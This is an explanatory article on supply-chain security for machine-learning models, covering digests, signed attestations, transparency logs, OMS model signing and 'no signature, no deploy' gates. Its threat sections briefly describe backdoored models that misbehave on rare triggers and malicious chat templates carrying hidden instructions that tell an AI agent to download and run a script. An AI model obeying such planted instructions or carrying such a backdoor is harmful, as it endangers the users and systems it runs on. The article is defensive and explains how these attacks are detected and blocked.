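# Attestable machine-learning pipelines: verifiable model lineage and "no signature, no deploy" policies

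## Signatures, attestations and the rule "no signature, no deploy"

An attestable machine-learning pipeline is a series of steps, from collecting data to packaging the finished model, in which each step produces a signed record of its inputs and outputs. A deployment gate at the end checks these records against a written policy, called "no signature, no deploy" for short, and blocks any model whose records are missing or wrong. Both ideas come from software supply-chain security, which deals with attacks on a program somewhere between its author and its user, and engineers were signing ordinary software long before they applied the same tools to neural networks.

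A hypothetical firm adapts a language model for its own use. It starts with an open-weight base model, whose numerical parameters (weights) anyone may download, and takes it through six steps.

| Step | Takes in | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Download | the publisher's release on a model hub | B, the base model: 8 billion parameters, 15 GB |
| Preprocess | D, a dataset of 52,000 instruction records | P, the same records in the form that training needs |
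| Train | B and P | A, an adapter: a small set of extra weights that adjusts B |
| Merge and quantize | B and A | Q, a single model with its weights rounded to 4 bits, about 5 GB |
| Package | Q and the software that runs it | I, a container image: one bundle with everything the service needs |
| Deploy | I | a running service on the firm's cluster |

Each of these files is an artifact, meaning anything that a pipeline consumes or produces. Nearly every step changes the bytes, and neither Q nor I is identical to anything that the publisher of B released. The publisher's signature on B, even if valid, therefore does not cover what the firm runs. Much of the machinery exists to link what the firm runs back to B.

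### Digests and signatures

A digest is the fixed-length output of a cryptographic hash function. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing one bit of Q produces a digest with no visible relation to the old one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest. The firm can therefore use a 64-character string to identify 5 GB of weights.

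A digest alone protects little, because anyone who can replace Q on a file server can usually replace the digest beside it too. A digital signature adds a secret, the private key, which the signer keeps while publishing the matching public key. The signer computes the signature from the digest and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that digest. At the firm, the release service signs the digest of Q, and the cluster checks the signature against the public key that the firm has on file for the service. The check does not detect a stolen key, so a signature made by a thief also passes.

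### Attestations

A bare signature has another weakness, which is that its meaning lies outside it. A valid signature on Q might mean that the firm's pipeline built the file, or that the security team approved it, or that it passed the tests. SLSA's *Software attestations* describes a raw signature as carrying one bit of information, whose meaning signer and verifier must settle between themselves beforehand, with a new set of keys for each further bit. (SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a graded specification for build records and for hardening the systems that build software.)

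An attestation puts the meaning into the signed text. It has an outer envelope, which holds the message and the signature, and inside that a statement. The statement has a subject, which identifies the artifact by digest; a predicate type, which names the format of the claim; and a predicate, which is the claim itself. For Q, with digests shortened and the type in words where a real statement would have a URI, it comes to something like this:

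```
subject:         Q, sha256 9f2c...
predicate type:  build provenance, version 1
predicate:       process:  merge-and-quantize job
                 inputs:   B, sha256 41d0...
                           A, sha256 c7e8...
signed by:       the firm's build service
```

With this layout, one key can sign any number of different claims, and software can read them. To check whether Q came from the approved job, a verifier looks for a statement with the right predicate type and reads the field.

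In-toto's *Statement layer specification*, part of an open framework for attestations about supply-chain steps, has verifiers match a subject purely by digest, and the name is optional. Renaming Q therefore doesn't break the match, and an attacker gains nothing by naming a different file "Q". A statement may list several digests of the same artifact under different hash functions, and two such sets match if any one digest agrees. The two parties must therefore agree on which hash functions to accept and exclude old, broken ones, because a match under a broken function would be enough even if the others are strong.

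"Attestation" has a second meaning in computing. In remote attestation, a processor signs a report about the code that one of its protected areas started with. SLSA warns against confusing the two. Here, "attestation" without "remote" always means a signed statement about an artifact.

### Transparency logs

Stolen keys remain a problem. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) traces the usual remedy to the web. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued the certificates browsers use to recognise websites. The response was Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of every certificate issued. The logs let a domain's owner detect a false certificate and act on it, but they do not prevent anyone from issuing one.

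A transparency log is append-only, meaning that anyone may add entries but nobody can later alter or delete one unnoticed. It is usually a Merkle tree. The log's operator hashes every entry, then hashes those digests in pairs, and repeats this until a single root digest represents the whole log. To prove that an entry is present, the operator provides the neighbouring digests along the path from that entry to the root, and the checker recomputes the root from them. The proof grows only with the logarithm of the log's size, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 digests per proof. Anyone who kept an earlier root can also demand proof that the old entries are still present and unchanged.

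Suppose the log lists a signature on a new version of Q, under the release service's identity, at an hour when the firm released nothing. Someone else has used that identity, and the firm can find out the same day, but only if somebody reads the log. According to Meiklejohn and colleagues, users can count on seeing the same version of a model as everyone else, but protection against a tampered version depends on publishers monitoring the log for signatures they did not intend.

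### Three questions, and a fourth that stays open

A person about to run a downloaded model might want to know whether the file is the one the publisher released, who the publisher is, and how the model was made. Signing covers the first two. If the file's digest matches the one in a validly signed statement, nobody has changed the file since it was signed, and the certificate ties the signing key to a name. Provenance, the record of the process, inputs and system that produced the model, shows how it was made.

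Google made the same distinction in an October 2023 proposal. A signature on a finished model can reveal that a hub, or an intruder who has taken over the hub, has swapped the file. It can't reveal a compromised training process or compromised source code, because the publisher would unknowingly sign the bad result. Suppose that someone in the firm's pipeline substitutes another file for P after preprocessing and before training. The release service would still sign the resulting Q, but the provenance records would show a mismatch between the digest the preprocessing job recorded as its output and the one the training job recorded as its input. The chain of these records from I back through Q and A to B, P and D is the model's lineage, which a verifier can follow link by link.

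Provenance still depends on trusting whoever states it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry project under the standards body OASIS, bases its scheme on this point and ends every claim with "as attested by identity A". The reader first decides whether to trust A, then checks the signature, and only then believes the content. If A turns out to have lied, the reader trusts A less in future. The cryptography prevents A from disowning the claim and anyone else from editing it, but the claim is only as reliable as A. A build service that fills in the fields automatically is a more reliable source than an engineer who types them in afterwards.

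Signatures and provenance do not show whether a model behaves well. The Coalition for Secure AI states that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, because those depend on the data and the training. Its scheme does allow signed claims about properties, such as a score on a named benchmark, and a gate can require one. This gives the firm a tamper-proof record of one measurement, which is useful but falls well short of showing how the model will behave. If D already held poisoned records when the firm acquired it, every digest would match, every signature would verify and the provenance would correctly list D, but Q would still be a bad model. If someone later discovered the poisoning, the firm could use the lineage to find every model it had trained on D.

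### Why models lean on records more than programs do

Google's proposal compares inspecting a model for planted behaviour with reverse-engineering a program to look for malware, and finds inspection insufficient for both. It treats models like other software, arguing that SLSA needs no special extensions for machine learning because training is a build and the training data is a dependency. It does acknowledge that the specification needed more work on describing datasets and pretrained models. The same tools may well work for models and ordinary programs, but users of models mostly lack the ways that users of ordinary programs have to manage without provenance records.

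A reviewer who distrusts a compiled program can often check its human-written source code for malicious lines. Model weights have no equivalent. The training script may be short and harmless, while the model's behaviour is encoded in billions of numbers whose purpose a reviewer can't determine by reading them.

Another is to rebuild. *in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) describes reproducible builds, in which several parties compile the same source independently and check that their results match. A mismatch exposes a tampered build without anyone having to trust the builder. Training can rarely be reproduced this way, because parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order on each run, and the rounding differences grow. If the firm retrained A from the same B and P, it would probably get a different digest, and the difference alone would not prove tampering.

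Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) point out in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that the team that trains a foundation model is generally not the team that deploys it. This makes the problem worse, because on an open hub like the one the firm's B came from, nothing shows that the uploaded file matches what came out of training. Publishers describe a model's training and intended uses in documents called model cards, but Meiklejohn and colleagues note that users must take these at face value, since nothing prevents a publisher from lying in them. Even the account name is weak evidence of who uploaded a file. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite researchers who found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, the largest such hub, each of which might have let a stranger upload files under someone else's name.

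Meiklejohn and colleagues consider two arguments for waiting, that machine-learning tooling is too unstable for a solution to last and that any workable solution would add too much overhead. They reply that hubs can adopt signing without changes to the training frameworks, which avoids most of the instability, and that almost all the overhead of signing a model comes from reading its files once to hash them. The overhead argument does look weak against signatures, but it is stronger against full provenance, which requires every job in the pipeline to produce records and someone to maintain the rules for reading them.

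### Where the practice came from

The current approach to securing the whole chain, rather than each link separately, dates from in-toto, which Torres-Arias and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in August 2019. A project owner signs a layout that states which steps must happen and who may perform each one. Each party then signs a record of the files that went into and came out of its step, and the end user's software checks these records against the layout. Torres-Arias and colleagues analysed three deployments and estimated that in-toto could have addressed between 83% and 100% of historical supply-chain attacks, though they were assessing their own design.

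Most developers skipped signing, largely because they had to look after keys for years. Sigstore, a response to the SolarWinds attack of 2020, removed most of that burden. A developer logs in with an existing account, receives a certificate that lasts about ten minutes, signs with a throwaway key and adds an entry to a public log. The 2022 paper *Sigstore* reported more than 2.2 million signatures, and the service reached general availability that October. A year later, Google proposed applying SLSA and Sigstore to models. A working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), with project leads from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool on 4 April 2025. The tool's file format is now known as OMS. Maruseac and colleagues called the release "just the first step" and said dataset signatures would follow. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller,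 2025) used the phrase "fully attestable ML pipelines" for a research prototype that combines signed records with trusted hardware. It described model signing as a building block that needs additional mechanisms to trace a model's full lineage.

### The rule itself

For the firm, the rule reads: *the cluster runs an image only if valid attestations of every required kind exist for its exact digest and for each artifact in its lineage, each signed by an identity that the policy names for that kind of claim.*

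Taken literally, the rule "no signature, no deploy" is nearly useless, because anyone can sign a file. An attacker who alters a model can sign the altered version with their own key, and the signature will be valid. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore prescribes that the consumer first check the signer's identity against the deployment policy, then the integrity of the model, then whatever else the attestation contains. The policy may also impose conditions that no attestation mentions, such as a ban on pickle, a Python file format that can execute code when a program loads it.

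The Coalition for Secure AI advises producers to sign an artifact as soon as it exists, since an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its publication. It advises consumers to verify as late as they can, ideally just before loading the model into memory.

The rule also has to be enforced automatically, without relying on people to choose to check. Torres-Arias and colleagues recount how attackers took over the website of Linux Mint, a free operating system, and redirected downloads to an altered disk image. Every package in the image was signed. Anyone who compared the altered file with the digests on the site would have found a mismatch, but too few people did, and within a couple of hours the attackers controlled about a hundred machines.

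An automatic gate takes that choice away from the person in a hurry, but it can also block good files. If an engineer at the firm quantizes the model on a laptop to save an afternoon and pushes the result to the cluster, the gate rejects it even if nothing is wrong with the file.

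## Choosing what a model must prove before it is deployed

Under the rule, a model needs valid attestations "of every required kind", so someone at the firm has to list those kinds. Each one adds work, because a job must produce the record, a service must sign it, and an engineer must deal with the good models that arrive without it. The firm can keep the list short by starting from attacks. For each attack, it requires the record that would look different if the attack had happened. If no record would look different, the firm needs some other defence.

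### Who can do harm, and where

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) considers an organisation that downloads a language model and adapts it, much as the firm does. The paper covers the risks of compromised dependencies, malicious files on model hubs, forged or missing provenance, and backdoored models, which behave normally until a rare trigger appears in the input.

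At the download step, someone who controls the hub or the publisher's account can alter B. A stranger can also upload an imitation under a similar name without breaking into anything. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of an OpenAI release that reached first place on the hub's trending list in May 2026, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers those numbers almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that looked machine-generated. The malware was in a script stored beside the model, and the instructions told users to run that script.

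Pickle files can run code without a separate script. They consist of instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer as the file loads, before anyone uses the model.

The training job and the container image also use external software libraries. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?* describes the 2022 attack on the nightly test builds of PyTorch, a widely used training framework. The attackers used dependency confusion, in which the installer fetches a public package instead of the package with the same name that the project keeps elsewhere.

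Suppose the firm hires a contractor to train A and pays for three passes over the 52,000 records. The contractor could run one pass, save about two thirds of the computing cost and still deliver a plausible adapter. It could also train on extra records it has no licence for and leave them off the list of inputs. The publisher of B could misdescribe the base model's training data in the same way. A dishonest contractor or publisher is harder to catch than a hub attacker, because it also writes the records of how the model was trained.

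### Five malicious models on a public hub

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a 26 November 2026 scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models from two uploaders, with 2,428 downloads by the next day. All five were in GGUF, a common format for running models on one's own computer. Two contained a Windows trojan, and the other three contained hidden instructions meant to make an AI agent download and run a script. Both uploaders used the chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the text the model reads.

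Düzgün acknowledges that, despite the title, the 2,428 downloads are not a count of victims, and nobody knows how many computers the malware reached. One researcher did the scan, though Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, checked parts of it for a German trade publication. By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but Ollama, another source of downloadable models, still offered a file with the same SHA-256 digest as a file in one of them, and its page showed 173 downloads.

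The uploader published the two trojan files on 22 and 24 November with clean chat templates, then replaced the templates on 26 November. If the firm had recorded the digest of an early copy, its gate would have rejected the altered version. But it would have kept accepting the early copy, which already contained the trojan and lacked only the trigger.

A ban on pickle would have let all five models through, because they used GGUF, one of the formats people recommend as a safer replacement. A list of accepted signers would have stopped them, because neither uploader would have been on it. But all five repositories advertised "uncensored" or similar variants, which often don't come from the original publisher, so anyone who wants such a model may find no version with an official signature.

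A signature also has to cover the chat template. GGUF keeps the template inside the model file, but other formats usually keep it in a separate one, as Düzgün notes. In those formats, a signature on the weights alone would miss a poisoned template.

### Three kinds of claim, each with a claimant

The Coalition for Secure AI, whose governing board approved its signing paper on 29 September 2025, sorts claims about a model into three kinds:

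- An integrity claim gives the model's digest. The publisher of B states that its release has the digest 41d0...
- A provenance claim gives the process and the inputs. The firm's build service states that the merge-and-quantize job made Q from B and A.
- A generic property claim gives some other fact about the model. The firm's evaluation service states that Q reached a certain score on a named test.

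All three name the party making the claim, because otherwise anyone could write "Q passed the safety test". The name also lets the firm accept different parties for different claims. For example, it might trust the publisher to state B's digest but want someone else to report B's test scores. The Coalition for Secure AI allows this by letting parties other than the producer add claims in separate attestations. It also argues that identifying the claimant makes an attack harder to hide, because the attacker must compromise the signing-key system as well as the system that generates the artifact and its claim.

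Losing trust after a false claim only deters someone with a reputation to lose. According to Cornelißen, the uploader of the trojan files used a new account and had already created twelve empty repositories named after models that people were expecting. Such a person can sign anything and start again under another name. The firm therefore needs a short list of identities it already trusts, because having no record of false claims isn't enough to make a signer trustworthy.

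The Coalition for Secure AI expects organisations to adopt signing in stages, and describes three maturity levels. At level 1, the producer signs the model as a sealed object, which ties its bytes to the producer's identity. Level 2 adds signed links between a model and its dependencies, so that a verifier can trace the model back to them. At level 3, structured records describe the development process, the model's properties and its compliance status, and software can check them against a policy. The coalition describes each level in a few sentences and gives no test for whether an organisation has reached it.

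The firm's rule requires level 3 for the steps the firm controls, but the firm can't impose that on the publisher of B. NVIDIA has signed every model published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, which is roughly level 1, and many publishers sign nothing. The Coalition for Secure AI asks for fallbacks that preserve whatever partial verification is possible. If B is unsigned, the firm could review one copy, sign that copy's digest and reject any other copy. This would protect the firm against later changes, but not against a bad first download.

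### Six claims about training and six about release

Tan and colleagues describe in more detail what the records should contain. Their four-page position paper has no experimental results yet, so the lists are a proposal that nobody has shown to be sufficient. They put the training claims into in-toto attestations, signed through Sigstore and tied to the artifact's digest. They don't specify who fills in each field, so the last column here assumes an automated pipeline like the firm's.

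| Training claim | Contents | Possible evidence | Machine or person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data lineage | dataset names, versions or digests, sampling policy | digests that the job computes as it opens the files | machine for digests, person for names and origin |
| Code lineage | training scripts, configuration, code version | version identifier from the code repository | machine |
| Dependencies and environment | exact library versions, digest of the base container image | the file that fixes library versions, and the image itself | machine |
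| Hyperparameter summary | optimizer, learning-rate schedule, batch size, random seeds, all hashed | the settings file that the job loaded | person chooses, machine hashes |
| Compute context | accelerator type, driver and toolchain versions, hashed | a query to the hardware driver | machine |
| Run metadata | start and end times, checksum of the training log, output digests | the log and the job scheduler's record | machine |

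A machine-generated field is only as trustworthy as whoever controls the machine. If the contractor trains A on its own servers, it can edit the log before hashing it or change the clock. In data lineage, the digest identifies D exactly, but a person supplies the description of D, such as "support tickets from customers who consented", and no hash can confirm that the description is true.

Hashing the fields protects trade secrets, but the firm's gate can't read a learning rate from a hash, so it can't enforce a policy on learning rates. The hash becomes useful in a dispute, when the contractor has to produce the original settings, because altered settings wouldn't match it.

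The release claims describe the finished artifact. They go into an AI bill of materials in the CycloneDX 1.6 format, which is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets, software and services that an AI system depends on.

| Release claim | Contents | Possible evidence | Machine or person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact identity | name, version, digest, optionally the signer | a signature over the digest | person for name and version, machine for digest |
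| Format guarantees | safe formats, with a ban on unsafe ones such as pickle | inspection of the files | machine |
| Embedded-code declaration | whether custom code, converters or loaders come with the model | a listing and scan of the files | person declares, machine can partly check |
| Static scan results | findings on malware, file formats and packages, with tool versions | the scanner's signed report | machine |
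| Evaluation and security summary | basic function and regression tests, with hashes | test scripts and logs | person chooses tests, machine runs them |
| Deployment requirements | network, file and GPU access that the model needs | a written permission policy that the cluster enforces | person |

The firm can check much of this second table itself, because it has the artifact and can recompute the digest, inspect the format, run its own scanner and repeat the tests. But the training claims concern past events, and the firm can't work out from A how many passes the contractor made. So when the firm vets signers, it should concentrate on the people and systems that sign training claims.

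Even when a claim can be checked, the check may be burdensome or inaccurate. A ban on pickle is easy to enforce, but *PickleBall* (2025) found that about 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories had pickle models, and that 21% of models existed only in that format. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked only at popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle in 929 of 10,023, or 9.3%. The two counts cover different sets of repositories, so they don't establish a decline, but a firm that uses recent models would probably lose fewer of them to a ban.

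Scan results are less reliable. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses for pickle files, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, about 25%. Hugging Face had no scan result for 685 of these models and had labelled the other 21 unsafe, so the rate for ordinary files may differ. Their own scanner wrongly flagged 0.7% and missed none of the malicious models, on a benchmark that they built. Cornelißen, citing the hub's documentation, reports that Hugging Face scans only files under 2 GB, and Q is about 5 GB. A claim that a scan found nothing should at least include the tool's name and version, as Tan and colleagues require, so that the firm knows which models to rescan when someone discovers a flaw in the tool.

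### The firm's list

Working through its threats, the firm might arrive at the following requirements, with the contractor training A and the firm doing everything else.

| Threat | Claim | Evidence | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters B on the hub or uploads an imitation | These files are the publisher's release of B | digests of all files, chat template included, and a signer on the firm's list | publisher of B |
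| B runs code when it loads | The download contains no pickle files and no scripts | format check and scan report on the firm's own copy | firm's download service |
| A malicious library gets into training | Training used only these library versions | version file and digest of the training image | contractor |
| A malicious library gets into I | Packaging used only these library versions | version file and digest of the base image | firm's build service |
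| Someone swaps P before training | A came from B and P | output digest from preprocessing, input digest from training | firm's build service and contractor |
| The contractor skips passes | Training made three passes over P | settings, log, start and end times | contractor |
| The contractor adds undeclared data | A came from B and P and nothing else | list of input digests | contractor |
| Someone deploys an old Q with a known fault | Q is the current version | version number and recent signing time | firm's release service |
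| Quantization damages the model | Q reaches the required score on a named test | test log with the digests of Q and the test set | firm's evaluation service |

The gate that Tan and colleagues propose would use claims like these to allow, quarantine or block an artifact. The row on old versions uses the signing time, which Infosecurity Magazine recommends checking alongside the signature and the authorised signer. This check is crude because re-signing an old file gives it a new date, so the firm would do better to keep a list of withdrawn digests as well.

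Two of the rows, where the firm suspects the contractor of skipping passes or adding data, are much weaker than the rest because the only evidence is a statement signed by the contractor. The statement still has some value, since a signed lie could matter in a contract dispute. The firm could get better evidence by making the contractor run the job on the firm's own build service, which would write the records without the contractor's help.

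### Threats that the table leaves open

A backdoor that was in B before its publisher signed it would pass the check in every row, and so would poisoned records in D. Tan and colleagues accept that static analysis can't fully detect backdoors. A good test score doesn't rule one out either. Infosecurity Magazine describes how researchers in 2023 altered a popular open model to spread targeted misinformation and uploaded it to a public hub. The altered model passed normal tests and misbehaved only on specific prompts.

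A contractor can also pass the check by training on its own servers, inventing a consistent log and leaving the extra data off the list, because all its signatures will still verify. A provenance record can show that P was used, but it can't rule out other data if the contractor wrote the list.

The requirements in the table also do not protect the firm from its own authorised people. An engineer who controls the build service can issue a false record under the service's identity, and the cluster may already be running the model by the time anyone notices the entry in a transparency log.

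Finally, every claim in the table concerns the model before it starts running, and an attacker can still manipulate a well-made, untampered Q through the text that users and documents feed it. Against this, Tan and colleagues rely instead on restricting what the running service can do, with minimal permissions, limited file access and controlled outgoing network traffic. If Q's container can't open connections to the outside, it is much harder for a manipulated model to send the firm's data to anyone.

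## Signing the model files

The firm's list begins with a signature from B's publisher covering every file in the release. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is an open format for such signatures, presented in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025). The firm can use the format's reference implementation, the `model_signing` program, to check B and to sign its own A and Q.

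### Why a digest of the weights is not enough

A released model is usually a folder. Suppose Q consists of a 5 GB weights file and three small files: a configuration, a tokenizer (the rules for splitting text into the units the model processes) and a chat template. The digest 9f2c... in the earlier example covers only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) evaluated an attack on a partly signed release like this and concluded that partial signing doesn't protect a model's behaviour when it runs. Signing the whole release and checking all of it when the model runs would prevent the attack. Open hubs rarely do this, because people there treat templates and configuration files as code that anyone may adjust.

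Signing each file separately would not tie the files together as one release. An attacker could put last year's chat template, with the firm's genuine signature, beside this year's weights. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) raises this objection to per-file signing. A signed list leaves a similar gap if the verifier only looks up each file's digest in it. That check can miss a renamed file, two swapped names or a deleted file, according to *Add in-toto format with hashes of shards as subjects*, a note in the program's development history.

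Another option is to pack the folder into one archive and sign the archive's digest. This would catch all of these changes, but Red Hat objects to it, mostly on grounds of efficiency. A small edit to the configuration means signing and distributing the whole archive again, and a device that needs only the weights must download everything to check them. Ordinary hash functions can process a file piece by piece, so checking a single signature with them doesn't require loading the entire model into memory, although Red Hat claims it does.

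### From a folder to a signed manifest

OMS signs a list of all the files, called a manifest. With the default settings described in Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, the program works as follows:

1. It lists the files in the folder, skipping those that belong to git, a version-control system, and any others that the user excludes. If it meets a symbolic link, which points to a file stored elsewhere, it stops with an error unless the user has allowed links.
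2. It hashes each file with SHA-256. The user can choose BLAKE2 or BLAKE3 instead, or have the program split large files into parts of 1 GB and hash each part.
3. It writes the manifest, which pairs each path with its digest.
4. It puts the manifest into an in-toto statement, signs the statement, and places both in an envelope.
5. It adds whatever a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a certificate, and saves everything as one JSON file in the format called a Sigstore bundle.

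For Q, the manifest comes to something like this:

```
model.safetensors      sha256 9f2c...
config.json            sha256 1b77...
tokenizer.json         sha256 e05a...
chat_template.jinja    sha256 84d3...
```

The bundle is a separate file, so signing leaves the model's files unchanged. The bundle has the same format whether or not the signer uses Sigstore's services.

To verify Q, the program first checks the signature on the manifest. If the signature is valid, it hashes the files again and compares the complete new manifest with the signed one. The person verifying must specify whose signature to accept. Signing has a default method, but according to the program's documentation, Sigstore's *model_signing*, verification has no sensible default.

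### Tampering with Q

With a key pair that the firm already holds, signing and verifying take one command each:

```
model_signing sign key Q --private_key release.key --signature Q.sig
model_signing verify key Q --public_key release.pub --signature Q.sig
```

If somebody then changes the folder, the documented rules give these results:

| Change after signing | What the comparison shows | Result |
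|---|---|---|
| None | The manifests match | Pass |
| One byte of the weights changes | A different digest for `model.safetensors` | Fail |
| Someone adds `helper.py` | A path that the signed manifest lacks | Fail |
| Someone renames `config.json` to `settings.json` | One listed path missing, one unlisted path present | Fail |
| Someone deletes `config.json` | A listed path missing | Fail |
| Someone edits the chat template and its digest in the manifest | No comparison, because the signature is already invalid | Fail |
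| Someone adds a file inside the `.git` folder | No difference, because the program skips that folder | Pass |

Red Hat ran the deletion test on one of IBM's Granite models and got the message "Signature mismatch". According to Sigstore's release notes (*Releases*), the message has included details of the cause since version 1.1.0.

Version 1.1.0 also added the `--ignore_unsigned_files` option, which makes the program accept extra files. This is convenient if the serving software writes temporary files beside the model, but it would also let `helper.py` through. The fake OpenAI release that HiddenLayer described had its malware in such a script beside the model, so the firm should leave the option off in its gate.

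Exclusions made at signing need the same care. The program records them in the signature and can skip the same files automatically at verification. If a publisher excludes `README.md`, anyone can later rewrite the instructions in it, including any that tell users to run a script.

A signature check can fail even when there has been no attack. IBM, which signs its Granite models, asks users to confirm that git has fetched the actual weights before they verify, since a git download may contain only small placeholders for large files.

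The worst fault in the release notes was in version 1.0.0 of the command-line program. When a signature check failed, the program could still print that verification had passed and exit with the code for success. An automatic gate normally reads that code, so a gate built on this version would have admitted altered models. Version 1.0.1 fixed the fault, but the firm should still test a deliberately damaged copy of Q after every update, because checks on good models would never reveal this kind of bug.

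### How long hashing takes

Hashing time is proportional to file size. At an assumed 500 MB per second, Q takes 10 seconds and B takes 30. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows a catalogue entry for a 131 GB model, which would take more than four minutes at the same speed.

Measured speeds depend heavily on the hash function. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, report hashing times of up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters. If its file used four bytes per parameter, or about 6.4 GB, the slowest function ran at about 250 MB per second. At that speed, Q would take 20 seconds and B a minute. SHA-256 is usually faster, because recent Intel and AMD processors have special instructions for it.

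The program can hash several files at once, which helps with B if its publisher split the weights into several files. It does little for Q, since nearly all of Q is one file. Splitting that file into 1 GB parts gives five pieces. Five processor cores, each hashing 500 MB per second, could hash them in about two seconds, provided the disk can supply 2.5 GB per second. Splitting the file also makes the manifest longer.

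Gan and Ghodsi argue that hashing on the main processor is too slow to repeat every time a model loads. It also doesn't suit systems that load weights straight into the memory of a graphics processor (GPU). Their prototype hashes on the GPU instead. They report that this is as much as 269 times faster with SHA3, but 1.1 to 30 times faster with SHA-256, which OMS uses by default. A firm that restarts its service a few times a day can probably spare ten seconds. The delay matters more on a cluster that starts new copies of the model whenever traffic rises.

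### Choosing a key

OMS works with several kinds of key, and the manifest is the same for all of them. The simplest is a key pair that the firm keeps itself, as in the commands above. Signing with it works without a network connection and leaves no public trace. But the firm has to protect the private key for years and give every verifier a new public key whenever it replaces the old one. It can reduce the risk of theft by keeping the private key in a hardware device that signs on request. The program has supported these devices through the standard PKCS #11 interface since version 1.1.0.

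If the firm's own certificate authority certifies that a signing key belongs to the release service, verifiers store only the authority's root certificate, and the firm can replace the signing key without changing anything on the cluster. This method also works offline and suits a firm that already runs an authority for its internal servers. As with a held key, though, a thief who copies the signing key can use it on another computer, and no log will record the use.

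Keyless signing does use a key, but only for a few minutes. When the firm's release workflow signs Q this way, these steps take place:

1. The platform that runs the workflow, for example GitHub Actions, acts as the identity provider. It issues a token stating which workflow is running, using OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "log in with Google" buttons.
2. The signing program creates a temporary key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
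3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that ties the key to the workflow.
4. The program signs the manifest and discards the private key.
5. Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, records the signature and the certificate, and returns a proof that the entry is in the log.

The bundle contains the certificate, the time of the log entry and the proof. A verifier can accept the signature long after the certificate expires, because the log entry shows that the signer used the certificate while it was valid.

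A person can sign through a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, but a workflow's identity is more useful for a gate. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), a GitHub workflow's identity includes the organisation, the repository, the workflow file and the branch. The firm could thus accept Q only if the release workflow on the main branch signed it. The verifier must also specify the identity provider, since the same name offers little assurance if it comes from an unknown provider.

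Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends keyless signing as the default for every machine-learning pipeline. The best reason to use it is the log, which the other two methods lack. But it makes the firm depend more on the security of its accounts, because anyone who takes over the release workflow can obtain a valid certificate.

The public log also raises a privacy problem. Each entry includes the certificate, which contains the identity. If the firm names a repository after a model it hasn't announced, anyone who reads the log can see that name and when the firm signed. A neutral repository name avoids this. The firm can also run a private copy of Sigstore, which keeps the entries internal, but the firm must then operate both the certificate authority and the log. Outsiders then can't check whether the firm has deleted anything.

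Sites without internet access can verify keyless signatures because the bundle contains the certificate and the proof. Sigstore lists offline verification as a feature, along with a way to fetch new verification keys, but an isolated site would have to import those keys by hand from time to time. The firm does need an internet connection to sign with the public service.

The firm never publishes Q, so it can reasonably sign it with a key kept in a hardware device and certified by the firm's own certificate authority. The cluster already has the root certificate, and few outsiders would have reason to watch the log for this firm's models. A firm that releases models publicly should lean towards keyless signing, since strangers don't have its root certificate and would have to find a trustworthy copy.

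### Who signs models today

Version 1.1.1 of the program came out on 10 October 2025. The Python Package Index (PyPI) still lists it as alpha software, although the project called version 1.0 its first stable release. Red Hat maintains its own build. PyPI's *recent updates for rh-model-signing* labels version 1.0.1 of that build, dated 27 April 2026, a "Tech Preview".

NVIDIA signs the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue with its private key and provides a public certificate for checking the signatures. Its instructions have users download the model, signature and certificate from the same service. An intruder who controlled that service could replace all three, so a firm using the models should confirm the certificate once through another channel and then keep its own copy. NVIDIA's illustration of its "Signed" badge shows Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The signature on such a model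 shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but the user still has to trust that NVIDIA obtained it properly from Meta.

IBM uses keyless signing for Granite, with an identity provider of its own. It calls the feature experimental and warns of breaking changes.

Google's security team tested automatic signing at Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets. In the prototype, described in OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), authors upload models as usual, and the hub signs each one under the uploader's account identity. This requires no extra work from authors, which probably matters a great deal for adoption. The signature distinguishes Meta's real account from a spoofed one, but someone who has stolen the real account would also get a valid signature. OpenSSF therefore overstates the benefit when it says users no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or from a spoofed account. Signing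 at upload also does not detect changes made between training and upload.

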